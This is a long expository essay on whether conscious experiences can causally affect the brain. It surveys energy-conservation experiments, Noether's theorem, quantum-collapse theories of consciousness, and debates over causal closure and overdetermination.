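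The two totals agreed closely. Over 45 days, with dogs that were fasting or eating fat, meat, or both, the measured heat averaged 0.47 per cent less than the calculated heat across seven series of days. For the total heat over all 45 days, the gap was about 0.3 per cent. Single days varied more, and on one day in November 1889 a dog gave off almost 4 per cent more heat than Rubner had calculated. Even so, *An American Physiologist Abroad* (Neswald 2010) credits him with proving that the conservation of energy applied to living organisms, "or, at least, to dogs."

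In the United States, Wilbur Atwater and his colleagues did the same for people, using a calorimeter with a chamber that a person could live in. Atwater and Rosa tested it by first generating a known quantity of heat inside with an electric current and then burning alcohol there, as they describe in *A New Respiration Calorimeter and Experiments on the Conservation of Energy*. Atwater continued the work with Francis Benedict, and their experiments of 1900 to 1902 appeared in *Experiments on the metabolism of matter and energy in the human body* (Atwater and Benedict 1903). According to a biographical page, *Wilbur Olin Atwater (1844-1907)*, Atwater completed more than 500 energy-balance experiments, and the system accounted for almost 100 per cent of the heat.

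These results are impressive, but a mind could add a good deal of energy to the body without detectably changing them. Rubner's smaller dog weighed just under five kilograms and typically gave off about 310 kilocalories a day. An error of 0.47 per cent in that figure is about 6,000 joules, enough to lift the dog 130 metres. A single nerve impulse uses far less than a millionth of a joule, so a mind could have triggered billions within the margin of error. A resting person gives off heat at roughly 100 watts, and a calorimeter accurate to one part in a thousand could not detect a contribution smaller than a tenth of a watt.

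A mental force that gave back all the energy it took would not have changed the energy totals, however strong it was, and neither would a mind that redirected energy already in the brain. The experiments therefore refute only the idea that minds supply a noticeable share of the body's energy, which interactionists need not believe.

Rubner did not think his experiments could refute conservation. He wrote that the principle did not need this proof, and that if the totals had disagreed, he would only have regretted that scientists could not yet control animal processes precisely enough. This was reasonable given the history of missing heat, but it means he would have treated a small surplus as an error rather than as evidence of a mental force.

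### Do conservation laws rule out non-physical causes?

Many philosophers have thought that experiments on animals are unnecessary because interactionism conflicts with physics. Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that a non-physical mind would have to change the paths of particles in the brain, which takes energy, and that such a mind has none to supply. David Lewis wrote in 1990 that if anything non-physical affects how particles move, physics is "Not just silent, not just incomplete—wrong."

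This argument overlooks a condition on the conservation laws. In 1918, the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a theorem linking conserved quantities to symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws governing a system the same. In a wide class of physical theories, a system's energy stays constant if the laws governing it are the same at all times, and its momentum stays constant if they are the same at all places.

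A weight on a spring illustrates the connection with time. Let *m* be the mass of the weight, *v* its velocity, *x* its distance from the resting point and *k* the stiffness of the spring. The total energy is ½*mv*² + ½*kx*². If *k* is constant, so is the total energy. But if someone stiffens the spring while it is stretched, the energy rises at ½*x*² times the rate at which *k* increases. The law governing the weight is then changing over time, so Noether's theorem no longer implies that its energy is constant. Physicists describe this as something outside the system acting on it, not as a violation of their laws.

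Interactionists can say the same about a brain. If a non-physical decision moves an electron at noon, the physical laws that govern an undisturbed brain don't fully describe what happens at noon, and there is no reason to expect the brain's energy to stay constant. In *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation* (2019), Alin Cucu and J. Brian Pitts recommend this reply. They think dualists have wasted effort looking for ways a mind could move matter without changing its energy, when they could accept that energy is not conserved where minds act. Conservation laws apply separately to each place and time, so if conservation failed in someone's brain, the sun's energy would not be affected. Cucu and Pitts conclude that a good objection to interactionism would have to come from studying the brain.

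Montero had made a related point in *What Does the Conservation of Energy Have to Do with Physicalism?* (2006). Energy is conserved in a closed system, but whether the physical world is closed to minds is the question in dispute. Lycan cites an earlier version of the reply, from Edward Averill and Bernard Keating in 1981. They distinguished the weak conservation laws that physicists use from stronger ones that philosophers have formulated. The weak laws are compatible with interactionism, while the stronger ones beg the question against it.

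Gibb argues that even a physicalist who assumes that energy is always conserved, and that none of it is non-physical, has not established Closure. Two further premises are necessary:

- Redistribution: nothing can redistribute energy or momentum without supplying some.
- Physical Determinability: something non-physical could help to determine a physical effect only by changing how much energy or momentum a physical system has, or by redistributing it.

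C. D. Broad seems to have rejected the first premise in 1925, when he suggested that mental events prompt transfers of energy between physical events without adding any. Gibb rejects the second because she thinks a mental event can remove an obstacle to a physical process.

Tiehen uses a similar idea to argue that no collection of physical facts could entail Closure. Suppose that a ghostly substance, ectoplasm, is about to stop a billiard ball on its way to a pocket. A second ghostly substance stops the ectoplasm, and the ball goes in. Every physical event happens as it does in our world, and no energy appears or disappears. But if the second substance had not acted, the ball would have stayed on the table, so the second substance is arguably a non-physical cause of the ball going in. The case shows that Closure does not follow from physics alone, but it gives us no reason to doubt Closure,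 since we have no reason to believe that such substances exist.

The argument from conservation also has defenders. Koksvik is an interactionist, but he argued in *Conservation of Energy Is Relevant to Physicalism* (2007) that Montero's reconstruction fails to capture why people see a conflict. The most natural way to improve the argument is to treat conservation as a generalisation from experience. In the 1920s, energy seemed to vanish when certain atomic nuclei decayed, and Niels Bohr was prepared to give up conservation. Wolfgang Pauli instead proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino, which experimenters detected in 1956. Physicists have repeatedly resolved apparent violations of conservation in this way, and one can infer, without assuming that minds are physical, that they would do so in brains too.

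Lowe warns that the conservation laws are open to question, and notes that Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold once proposed a universe in which new matter continually appears. But cosmologists later abandoned that theory because of the evidence, so it does little to weaken the generalisation. The interactionist's better reply is that the evidence for the generalisation does not include cases of minds acting on brains. Studies of nuclear decay would not have revealed an exception that occurs only where there is experience.

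In *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2022), Pitts later argued that Einstein's general theory of relativity makes interactionism harder to defend. Some dualists had hoped the theory would help them, because it makes it hard to say where gravitational energy is located. But Einstein's equations have solutions only if the energy and momentum of matter balance in a certain way at every point, so a mind's influence cannot simply be added to them. In the simplest case, that influence would have to be the same everywhere and at all times, and therefore zero. More complicated models may avoid this result. This objection assumes only that general relativity remains true when something acts on the physical world from outside, whereas the traditional objection assumes that nothing does.

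### Carroll on the physics of everyday life

The physicist Sean Carroll offers a reason to doubt that there are undiscovered forces in the brain, and it does not depend on searching brains for them. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), he argues that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday phenomena, including chemistry and biology. These laws, which he calls the Core Theory, combine the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity. Nobody knows what dark matter is or what happens inside a black hole, but Carroll claims that discoveries about such things will not change what we expect of the atoms in a table or a brain.

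He is confident because a quantum field theory applies within a specified range of energies, and within that range, particles too heavy to have been discovered can make only tiny corrections to its predictions. Physicists have tested the Core Theory at energies far above those in the brain. The chemical reactions in a neuron involve a few electronvolts per molecule, while the largest collider smashes protons together at trillions of electronvolts.

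An unknown force that affected neurons would have to act on the electrons, protons or neutrons in them. In quantum field theory, a force comes with a particle, and a particle that can push an electron can also appear when an electron collides with its antiparticle. Experimenters should therefore have produced the particle already, unless it is very heavy or interacts very weakly. The force from a very heavy particle would reach across only a minute fraction of an atom's width, and a particle that interacts very weakly could not noticeably affect a neuron. Experimenters have also looked for unknown forces that act over longer distances, and have found that any such force between ordinary objects must be much weaker than the electrical forces on which neurons depend.

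This is the best evidence against mental forces of the kind that Newton's followers believed in. An interactionist can respond that experiences act through a psychophysical law rather than a new particle. The law would make electrons behave differently in a conscious brain, which collider experiments have not tested. Carroll has challenged proponents of such views to write down how the equations for the electron should change. The challenge is fair because everything physicists know suggests that an electron responds only to conditions at its location, whereas this law would make its behavior depend on how billions of neurons around it were arranged. The law is possible, but it would be unlike any other that physicists have found.

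Carroll's argument has a second limit. The Core Theory is a quantum theory, and physicists disagree about whether and how wave functions collapse. If experiences cause the collapse, as Wigner suggested, they could affect the brain without any new force. Even if the Core Theory fixes the chance of every event in a brain, interactionists can still say that physical states determine those chances without causing the events.

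### Violations that no one could have noticed yet

Saad says he is unimpressed by the empirical case for Closure. He accepts that the evidence rules out some violations. For example, we would know by now if experiences made people immune to gravity. But he describes two forms of interactionism that the evidence does not rule out. In one, experiences cause quantum states to collapse. In the other, they slightly change patterns of neural firing, and ordinary physical processes then amplify those changes into behaviour. Both theories make predictions that nobody can yet test.

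A direct test of the second theory would compare how neurons fire with how physics predicts they should fire, in the same brain with and without experience. This would be very difficult because neurons are noisy, so detecting a slight bias would take an enormous number of observations. The experimenter would also have to allow for the many physical differences between an awake brain and an anaesthetised one.

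Saad is right about direct tests, but Carroll's argument bears on theories that no one has tested in brains. If electrons obey the same laws everywhere physicists have looked, that is some evidence that they obey them in brains too. How strong this evidence is depends on how seriously one already takes dualism. Someone who finds the zombie argument convincing has a reason to think that brains are special, and will generalise less confidently from collider experiments. Saad thinks it reasonable to adopt something like Closure as a working hypothesis.

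### Can scientists of consciousness assume Closure?

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021) raise a different kind of doubt in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*. They argue that if Closure is true, no experiment can decide between theories of consciousness that respect it. One such theory is global workspace theory, on which people are conscious of information when it is available to many systems across the brain.

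Let *P* be the set of all the physical events that natural science, including future science, describes. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the physical events to which two theories of consciousness are committed. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Both theories respect Closure, so they add nothing to *P* and change nothing in it. *P*₁ and *P*₂ are therefore both parts of *P*.
2. Every experimental result has to be stored somewhere, such as on a hard disk, on paper or briefly in the sound waves of someone's voice.
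3. Physical events determine what is stored. The data on a hard disk, for instance, depend entirely on how tiny regions of its surface are magnetised.
4. Both theories have to include the events in the storage device, since otherwise there would be no experiment.
5. So *P*₁ determines the same data as *P*, and so does *P*₂. (From 1, 3 and 4)
6. So the two theories allow exactly the same results in every experiment to which both apply. (From 5)

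Kleiner and Hartmann call an assumption unscientific if it prevents experiments from distinguishing between any two theories that obey it. They conclude that Closure is unscientific by this standard and that researchers must abandon it.

The theorem needs substantial assumptions. It treats a theory as respecting Closure only if every physical event it posits belongs to *P*, the events that science describes in the actual world. This is stronger than saying that physical events have physical causes. A neuroscientist might believe that every report has a sufficient physical cause and wrongly predict that a volunteer will report seeing a flash. Her theory posits a report that never happens, so it doesn't respect Closure under this definition, although she never suggested that anything non-physical was at work. An experiment could refute her theory. Kleiner and Hartmann acknowledge such cases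 but set them aside because they compare theories that share one account of physical events.

They also have to show that causal closure implies their version of closure, which is about what theories may include. They admit that this requires a notion of the physical that rules out new physical entities whose effects the physical sciences do not explain.

Within these limits, the theorem identifies a real difficulty. Suppose a picture flashes on a screen and a volunteer says she saw nothing. On one theory, activity at the back of her brain was enough for her to see it. On another, she did not see it, because the information never spread more widely. Both theories fit the same neural activity and the same words, so the recorded data alone cannot show which is correct.

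Researchers usually decide between the two theories by assuming that people's reports of their experiences are generally accurate, which favours the second. Kleiner and Hartmann can object that, if Closure is true, no experiment could test this assumption either, because the volunteer would have said the same words whichever theory was right. But Staudacher's reply to Pauen about memory applies here too, and trusting reports of experience may be no worse than trusting memory. Even if it is worse, it would follow only that experiments cannot answer some questions about consciousness, which would not be evidence that anything non-physical moves the volunteer's lips.

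## Rejecting Closure: experiences that change the course of physical events

Interactionists who reject Closure hold that some physical events in a conscious brain go differently than they would under physical law alone. A good enough experiment could show that they are wrong, a risk that other dualists avoid. In a remark that Koksvik quotes at the start of a defence of interactionism, the physicalist David Lewis called the view "a worthy opponent, daring to face empirical refutation", though he expected science to discredit it eventually.

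Saad thinks the evidence leaves open two forms of interactionism, both of which reject Closure. He calls them ampliative interactionism, which relies on small changes in neural firing, and quantum interactionism, which relies on the collapse of wave functions. On either view, a wince need not have a sufficient physical cause at the time of the pain, so the pain can help cause it without overdetermining it.

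### Small pushes on neurons

Brains constantly amplify small changes. The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts below the outside. If the difference shrinks to about 55 millivolts, the neuron fires a full-sized impulse, however narrowly it crossed the threshold. A mind could therefore make a neuron fire by causing only the last few millivolts of change.

Summhammer (2024), in *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws*, estimates how small a mental intervention could trigger a nerve impulse. He calculates that about 1,800 positive ions would have to cross the membrane of a four-micrometre stretch of nerve fibre, at the point where impulses start, to bring it from rest to threshold. This is probably too low, since the standard figure for a membrane's capacitance, one microfarad per square centimetre, implies about 47,000 ions. Even that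 is a tiny fraction of the more than four billion potassium ions in the same stretch.

A dualist who rejects Closure still has to explain what moves the ions in the brain. According to *Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws*, the conscious self modifies the electromagnetic interactions between particles, and appealing to quantum indeterminism does not avoid a departure from the laws of physics. Anyone who holds this view has to meet Carroll's challenge to write down how the equations for the electron change inside a conscious brain.

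There is little experimental evidence on whether a non-physical mind influences the brain. Burns (1999) acknowledged in *Volition and Physical Laws* that no physics experiment had established that volition exists. But Cucu, in *Turning the Tables*, surveys research on the neurophysiology of voluntary action and finds none that specifically addresses the question.

### How much energy can quantum uncertainty hide?

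Many interactionists have hoped that quantum chance would let minds act without breaking any law. The physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles made the best-known proposal of this kind in 1992. Neurons signal by releasing chemical transmitters from tiny sacs called vesicles, but an impulse reaching the end of a nerve fibre does not always cause a release. Beck and Eccles modelled the release as a particle meeting an energy barrier, which it tunnels through or bounces off by quantum chance. They suggested that an intention momentarily raises the probability of release in selected areas of the cortex. In *The effect of silent thinking on the cerebral cortex*, Eccles drew on the physicist Henry Margenau's idea that the mind may be a field like the probability field of quantum mechanics, which carries no energy.

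Critics asked whether quantum effects are big enough for this. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the uncertainty in a system's energy multiplied by an associated length of time is at least *ħ*/2, where *ħ* is a very small constant. Some interactionists have inferred that a mind could change a system's energy without detectably violating any law, provided that the change multiplied by its duration stayed within *ħ*/2. In 1999 the biologist David Wilson calculated that moving a vesicle would exceed this limit. *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014), by the neuroscientist Peter Clarke, reached a similar conclusion about ion channels, the pores through which ions enter and leave a neuron.

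Clarke supposes that a mind alters a calcium channel for ten milliseconds. Since *ħ* is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, the uncertainty principle could hide about 5 × 10⁻³³ joules for that long. Each molecule has roughly 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of thermal energy at body temperature, nearly a trillion times more. Clarke's own figure for the hidden energy, quoted in Discover's *Could quantum mechanics save the soul?*, is 5.2 × 10⁻³⁰ joules. This is a thousand times more than the formula gives, but still about a billion times less than the thermal energy, and far too little to disrupt even the weakest kind of chemical bond. The uncertainty principle could hide as much energy as a molecule's thermal energy for only about a hundredth of a trillionth of a second, which is too short for a channel to open.

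Clarke also rejects the reply that the brain might amplify tiny quantum changes, as in the butterfly effect. Such a brain would presumably also amplify the much larger effects of heat, and neurons work only because they resist those effects.

These estimates refute the idea that minds borrow energy within the limits of the uncertainty principle. They count much less against the idea that a mind selects among outcomes that are already physically possible, since it need not supply any energy. Clarke accepts that other forms of quantum indeterminism can be much larger than the kind he calculates, but finds that nobody has shown they matter in the brain. The argument from heat also works only if the mind's influence is as disorganised as heat. Random pushes on 10,000 ions mostly cancel out, leaving a net effect of about 100 pushes in one direction, but coordinated pushes would add up.

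### Selecting outcomes

When an ion collides with a water molecule, quantum mechanics describes the result as a superposition, a combination of all the directions in which the two might fly apart. Each direction has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of that direction, according to the Born rule. Energy and momentum are conserved whichever direction becomes actual. In his theory of coordinated selection, Summhammer proposes that the mind picks the direction it wants, however improbable, and repeats this over billions of collisions until enough ions have drifted to where they will make the neuron fire.

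Summhammer distinguishes selecting an outcome from changing its probability. To make a particle more likely to tunnel through a barrier, a mind would have to alter the forces between the particle and the barrier, but it would not have to alter any forces to select a tunnelling that was already possible. An atom of uranium-238 has a lifetime of billions of years, but it may decay within the next hour without violating any physical law. He thinks Beck and Eccles really meant this kind of selection.

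Summhammer is right about a single atom, but not about thousands of ions. In one version of his model, 3,800 charges out of 30,400 have to move from one half of a small region to the other. This is like tossing a fair coin 30,400 times and getting 19,000 heads instead of about 15,200. He puts the probability at around 10⁻⁴⁰⁴ and accepts that such an event would violate the second law of thermodynamics, according to which isolated systems tend towards disorder. So his model conserves energy but violates the quantum probabilities. If such events happened whenever people made decisions, the Born rule would be false of their brains.

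An experiment could in principle reveal such a violation. The ions would cool their surroundings by only a few billionths of a degree, too little to detect among the ordinary temperature differences within cells. Summhammer thinks a more promising approach is to record the voltages of a neuron and the neurons that feed into it, and look for firings that its inputs do not explain. He admits that this is hard when a neuron has thousands of inputs. A more speculative suggestion is to place a tiny capsule of salt solution next to the neuron, in case the mind also moves the ions there.

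### Chalmers and McQueen's theory of collapse

Quantum interactionists can avoid such violations if they hold that experiences trigger collapses without selecting the results. A system's wave function normally changes smoothly and predictably, according to the Schrödinger equation. Textbooks say that it collapses to a random result when someone makes a measurement, but they don't define measurement precisely. Wigner suggested in 1961 that consciousness triggers the collapse. Chalmers and McQueen (2021) develop this suggestion into a mathematical theory in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*. They explore the theory without endorsing it, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation, on which wave functions never collapse.

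They point out that the usual reasons for dismissing the idea depend on each other. Many physicists reject it because it leads to dualism, while many philosophers reject interactionist dualism because they believe physics leaves no room for a non-physical cause. But collapse seems to leave room for one, so neither reason counts against someone who accepts both the idea and interactionist dualism.

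Suppose a particle is in a superposition of being on the left and being on the right. A detector measures its position, and the detector's pointer enters a superposition too. A woman looks at the pointer, and the superposition spreads to her eyes and through her brain until it reaches the physical correlate of consciousness, the brain states that go with particular experiences. If nothing intervened, she would be in a superposition of seeing the pointer on the left and seeing it on the right. On the simplest version of the theory, a fundamental law forbids superpositions of experiences, so her experience becomes definite, and her brain, the pointer and the particle become definite with it.

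This version fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement stops a system from changing. Under the Schrödinger equation, a sleeping brain could wake only by passing through superpositions of asleep and awake that are at first almost entirely asleep. The state is like an arrow that turns 90 degrees from asleep to awake. If a measurement is made after the arrow has turned by an angle *θ*, it finds the brain asleep with probability cos² *θ*, in which case the arrow returns to the start. With *n* evenly spaced measurements, the probability that the brain stays asleep throughout is cos²(90°/*n*) raised to the power *n*. This is 78 per cent for ten measurements, 97.6 per cent for a hundred and 99.75 per cent for a thousand.

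A law that forbids superpositions altogether has the same effect as continuous measurement, so the probability that a system stays in its current state becomes 100 per cent. Under such a law, nobody could wake from a nap, and consciousness could never have appeared in a universe that began without it.

Chalmers and McQueen therefore propose that superpositions of experiences are possible but unstable. They borrow the mathematics from the physicist Philip Pearle, whose theory makes superpositions of where matter is located collapse gradually. The general equation for the change in a wave function *ψ* over a short time *dt* is:

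*dψ* = [−*iH dt* + √*λ* (*A* − ⟨*A*⟩) *dW* − (*λ*/2)(*A* − ⟨*A*⟩)² *dt*] *ψ*

The term with *H* gives the ordinary Schrödinger evolution. *A* is the quantity that resists superposition, ⟨*A*⟩ is its average value in the current state, *λ* sets the speed of collapse, and *dW* is random noise. If *A* has the same value in every part of the superposition, the last two terms are zero and nothing collapses. Otherwise the weights of the parts change at random until one part has all the weight, much as gamblers might bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one of them has all the money. A gambler who starts with 60 dollars out of a total of 100 wins 60 per cent of the time. Likewise, the chance that a part ends up with all the weight equals its initial weight, as the Born rule requires.

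To apply the equation, Chalmers and McQueen need a physical quantity that varies with experience. They use Φ, from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. Φ measures how far a system's causal powers exceed those of its parts. Two switches that keep copying each other's positions have a Φ of 1, and the theory implies that this pair is slightly conscious unless it is part of a larger system with a higher Φ.

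Φ alone is not enough for *A*, because it measures only how much consciousness there is. Seeing a green screen and seeing a blue one may involve the same Φ, in which case a superposition of the two would never collapse. Okon and Sebastián, who use Φ in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018), reply that such superpositions are extremely unlikely in practice, but Chalmers and McQueen regard the green and blue screens as a clear example. Chalmers and McQueen use a more detailed quantity, the Q-shape, which describes what the present state of each part of a system implies about the system's past and future states. The pair of switches has the same Φ when one is on as when both are off, but a different Q-shape. The more the Q-shapes in a superposition differ, the faster it collapses.

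The theory has the strange consequence that people are often in brief or slight superpositions of experiences, and it is unclear what that would be like. Someone in such a superposition would report seeing the pointer in one place, so it would not be like double vision, which people can report. Chalmers and McQueen consider these superpositions a significant drawback. They also have to set a speed of collapse that is slow enough for people to wake up but fast enough that they never notice a superposition.

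### Testing whether experiences cause collapse

A superposition that has not collapsed can produce interference, a pattern in which the alternatives reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. Physicists have observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, so the positions of molecules that size do not quickly collapse by themselves.

Chalmers and McQueen suggest using a quantum computer to put the pair of switches into a superposition of two Q-shapes. Interference would refute the combination of standard integrated information theory and fast collapse. A device built in 2016 came close to this test by putting two quantum bits into a superposition of swapping and not swapping their values, but the bits did not influence each other in both directions, so their Φ was apparently zero. Chalmers and McQueen describe how trapped ions might supply the missing feedback, and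 they expect the simple theory to fail such a test. Its defenders could then say that only systems with a higher Φ are conscious. Raising the threshold once would be reasonable, but if they raised it after every failure, the experiments would stop counting against the theory.

The decisive experiment would put an isolated person into a superposition of two experiences. Interference would be strong evidence against the view that human consciousness collapses wave functions. Finding none where quantum mechanics predicts it would be a reason to think that people do collapse them. Even then, the experiment could not show whether the experience or its physical correlate caused the collapse, since the two always occur together. Chalmers and McQueen admit that the experiment is far-fetched and suggest simulating a brain on a quantum computer instead, which would be somewhat more feasible.

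### What experience adds if the probabilities stay the same

Suppose a man's brain state gives him a 70 per cent chance of reaching for tea and a 30 per cent chance of reaching for coffee. On Chalmers and McQueen's theory, the collapse produces an experience of choosing either tea or coffee, with those probabilities, and the matching movement follows. They concede that consciousness then has only "a sort of dice-rolling role". If some physical property had triggered the collapse instead, zombies would have reached for tea just as often. They reply that a description of behaviour that fits zombies equally well leaves out what causes our behaviour, and they don't see why consciousness needs a role that nothing else could fill.

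The reply saves Efficacy, but it gives experience less influence than most interactionists want. Experience makes the outcome definite without making tea any more likely than coffee. William James's objection to epiphenomenalism therefore applies here too. If pleasure and pain exchanged their physical correlates and the structure of experience stayed the same, the probabilities would also stay the same. The theory departs from Closure only in that experience ends the superposition. The brain's state before the collapse still fixes the probability of each movement, as Closure requires when it is stated in terms of chances.

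The physicist Henry Stapp tries to give the mind more influence while keeping the same probabilities. On his view, the mind chooses which property of the brain to measure and when, and the results follow the Born rule. Measuring the same property repeatedly can hold a pattern of brain activity in place (the Zeno effect), and changing the measurement slightly each time can move the pattern. Under the Born rule, a hundred small steps would have a 97.6 per cent chance of turning the arrow through the full 90 degrees. An intention could therefore make an action much more likely.

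But as Summhammer observes, the brain would then end up in a state that would have been very unlikely if the mind had left it alone, so this still departs from what physics predicts for an undisturbed brain. Stapp also needs something to determine what the mind measures. Chalmers and McQueen note that he adds a separate process for this and treats it as primitive. This leaves unexplained most of what people want to know about how intentions work.

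Chalmers and McQueen also mention the option that experiences of acting bias the collapse towards more intelligent choices. They find this unattractive because it loses the simplicity of quantum mechanics, but they think it may be consistent with current evidence. An interactionist who wants the feeling of pain to make a wince more likely must accept either something of this kind or the small pushes of the ampliative view.

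### The neural discernment problem

A mind that pushed neurons or biased their collapse would have to affect the right ones. In *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?*, Shiller calls this the neural discernment problem. It develops Kim's pairing problem, which is to explain why a person's mind moves that person's body and nobody else's. Shiller asks the same question about neurons within a single brain. The neurons that control the feet differ from those that control the hands mainly in what they connect to, and not systematically in their own make-up.

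Suppose someone decides to pick up a cup of tea. Unconscious processes can work out how hard to grip and how far to tilt the cup, but the mind must at least produce a representation of the goal in the brain. That probably requires activity in a large and scattered group of neurons, and a moment later the mind will need a different group. Shiller thinks it very implausible that billions of such differences in the mind's influence on neurons have no explanation, and he argues that the available explanations do not work.

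A mind might affect particular neurons because it occupies the same space as they do. It would then need a very contorted shape that changed with every decision. Worse, its shape would determine what it did, so the painfulness of a pain would have no effect, just as epiphenomenalists claim. Descartes's idea of a special union between mind and body could explain why a mind affects one brain, but the mind would need many such unions to affect different groups of neurons. Something would also have to set up these unions in a developing brain, whose neurons are as hard to tell apart as those in a developed one.

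Positing hidden properties that match mental states with groups of neurons raises similar difficulties. A brain might produce a mind suited to itself, but this would not explain the tens of thousands of separate matches within it. The remaining option is that mental states simply have the effects they do, but then there would be no reason why a decision to raise an arm raises the arm rather than stamping a foot.

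Chalmers and McQueen's theory largely avoids the problem, because an experience collapses its own physical correlate and doesn't have to single out other neurons. But the experience then has no control over which action follows, so interactionists who want experiences to guide behaviour still need a solution.

Saad has proposed two accounts of the laws by which experiences could change the course of physical events. The first is a teleological law, which biases experiences towards effects that they make it rational to bring about. Such a law picks out neurons by what their firing would lead to, so it does not matter that the neurons look alike. If someone wants tea, the law favours whichever pattern of firing leads to picking up the cup. The second, from 2025, is a more general recipe for laws of this kind. Among the effects that the other laws do not forbid an experience from causing, the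 experience causes whichever one maximises some quantity, such as rationality, entropy, integrated information, or the match between what the experience represents and what the brain represents. Saad offers these as toy laws, to show that interactionists can at least state simple ones.

The teleological law would solve the discernment problem and explain why pain leads to avoidance, but it is very different from any law that physicists have found. Some physical laws do seem to refer to a goal, such as the rule that light bends as it enters water because it takes the quickest route. However, physicists can derive that rule from equations about what light does at each point along the way, and nobody has derived the rationality of an action from equations about ions. If the teleological law selected quantum outcomes for their rationality, it would also generally change their probabilities, so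 the statistical objection to Summhammer's model would apply to it too.

Saad's second solution is a mirroring law, on which an experience causes every physical effect of the brain state that immediately produced it. The brain state is already connected to the right neurons and acts on them, so the experience acts on the same ones. This requires no deviation from physical law and is compatible with Closure, but every movement an experience causes also has a sufficient physical cause.

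## Rejecting Non-Overdetermination: experiences as additional sufficient causes

Many philosophers would reject Saad's mirroring law because it gives a wince two sufficient causes. Overdeterminist dualists accept that the pain and the brain state are each sufficient to cause the wince. On their view, experiences affect behaviour and Closure is true, but Non-Overdetermination is false.

Eugene Mills defended this view in a 1996 paper, "Interactionism and Overdetermination". A year later, Mills (1997), in *Interactionism and Physicality*, called it "overdeterministic interactionism" and said that it spares interactionists from having to deny Closure. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

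1. The wince has a sufficient physical cause, a brain state. (Closure)
2. Closure does not limit how many other causes the wince has.
3. The pain is also sufficient, in the circumstances, for the wince. (This is a strong form of Efficacy.)
4. The pain is not the brain state. (Non-Physicality)
5. So the wince has two sufficient causes, and it would have happened if either had occurred without the other.
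6. Effects can have two such causes, as when two marksmen kill the same man.
7. So interactionism and Closure can both be true.

Line 5 implicitly commits the dualist to the view that pains have the power to violate Closure. If a pain occurred without any brain state sufficient for a wince, the wince would still happen, and it would have no sufficient physical cause. Pains never violate Closure, because they always occur alongside a brain state that would have had the same effect. Nobody can test this by producing a pain without a brain state, so the evidence for line 3 cannot come from experiments.

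Mills infers that if some physical events have more causes than they need, a finished physics could leave out some of those causes, since it only has to include enough to explain the events. Physicists could therefore completely explain every movement of a human body without mentioning pains, even if pains caused some of those movements.

Meixner (2005), in *Physicalism, Dualism, and Intellectual Honesty*, questions the ban on overdetermination that physicalists need alongside Closure. His example is the claim that every effect has only one cause, which he calls "certainly not of the undeniable kind". He is right, since an anvil and a brick can jointly cause one reading on a scale. But physicalists need only the weaker claim that behaviour does not systematically have two sufficient causes, which is much harder to dismiss. Richard Fumerton is another dualist who has been willing to reject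 it.

### Redundancy

Philosophers often treat systematic overdetermination as obviously bad without saying why. Sider (2003) looked for the reason in *What's So Bad about Overdetermination?* while reviewing a book by Trenton Merricks, who had argued that baseballs do not exist. According to Merricks, if a baseball existed as well as its atoms, both would cause the window it hit to shatter, and one cause is enough. Sider considers this a natural extension of the exclusion argument about minds, so anyone who finds it absurd has reason to ask what justifies the ban on overdetermination.

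Non-Overdetermination might rest on the idea that two sufficient causes cannot both act. Sider suspects that people who think this picture causation as a fluid that one cause uses up, leaving none for the other. None of the theories of causation he considers supports this picture. If causes raise the probability of their effects, for example, a pain and a brain state can both raise the probability of a wince. But he does not consider theories on which causes transfer energy or momentum to their effects. Those are closer to the fluid picture, because a muscle cannot get the same energy from two sources.

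Even if overdetermination is possible, it may be unreasonable to believe in it. In an example from *Overdetermination and Causal Connections*, Holmes thinks one sniper shot the victim, while Watson thinks two snipers, acting independently, hit him at the same moment. Watson could be right, but he needs much stronger evidence than Holmes. Someone who thought that every event had both a natural cause and a divine one would be making Watson's mistake on a much larger scale. Overdeterminist dualists may be making the same mistake about pains.

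Sider thinks the only sensible objection to overdetermination is that it posits more causes than we need. He thinks this merely shows that we cannot infer a second cause from an effect that the first cause already explains, and we may have some other reason to believe in the second cause. Mills makes the same reply for dualists. They usually rely on arguments about what could exist without what, such as Kripke's, rather than inferring that pains are non-physical from the way people wince. Physicalists have to answer those arguments, not just appeal to parsimony.

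This defends the belief in non-physical pains, but not the belief that they cause winces. Epiphenomenalists believe in the same pains and the same brain states, and they predict the same behaviour with fewer causal relations. Ockham's razor therefore favours epiphenomenalism over overdetermination, unless we have some independent reason to think that pains cause winces.

Most people are convinced that experiences have physical effects, and that conviction is some evidence that they do. Overdeterminists can also say that a woman's pain helps to cause her belief that she is in pain, which epiphenomenalists must deny. But this advantage is smaller than it may seem, because if the brain state is enough to make her say "I am in terrible pain", she would have said it without the pain, provided that the brain state had still occurred. Epiphenomenalists say the same, and many people find it the most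 disturbing part of their view.

### Coincidence

Sider imagines a paranoid man who thinks every shooting involves two gunmen acting independently. Besides believing in too many gunmen, he has to believe that they keep firing at the same target at the same moment by chance. If every wince has two sufficient causes, the dualist seems to have to accept a similar series of coincidences. *Explanatory Exclusion, Over-Determination, and the Mind-Body Problem* presses this objection and concludes that only a relation between mind and body could remove the coincidence, and that accepting such a relation means denying overdetermination. Schlosser, in *Causal Exclusion and Overdetermination*, also holds that overdetermination requires independent causes.

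Sider replies to the charge of coincidence that necessary truths link the two causes, and he adds that the necessity need not be metaphysical, since a law of nature is enough. Dualists already believe in such laws. If a psychophysical law ensures that pain occurs whenever C-fibres fire, their occurring together is no more a coincidence than thunder accompanying lightning.

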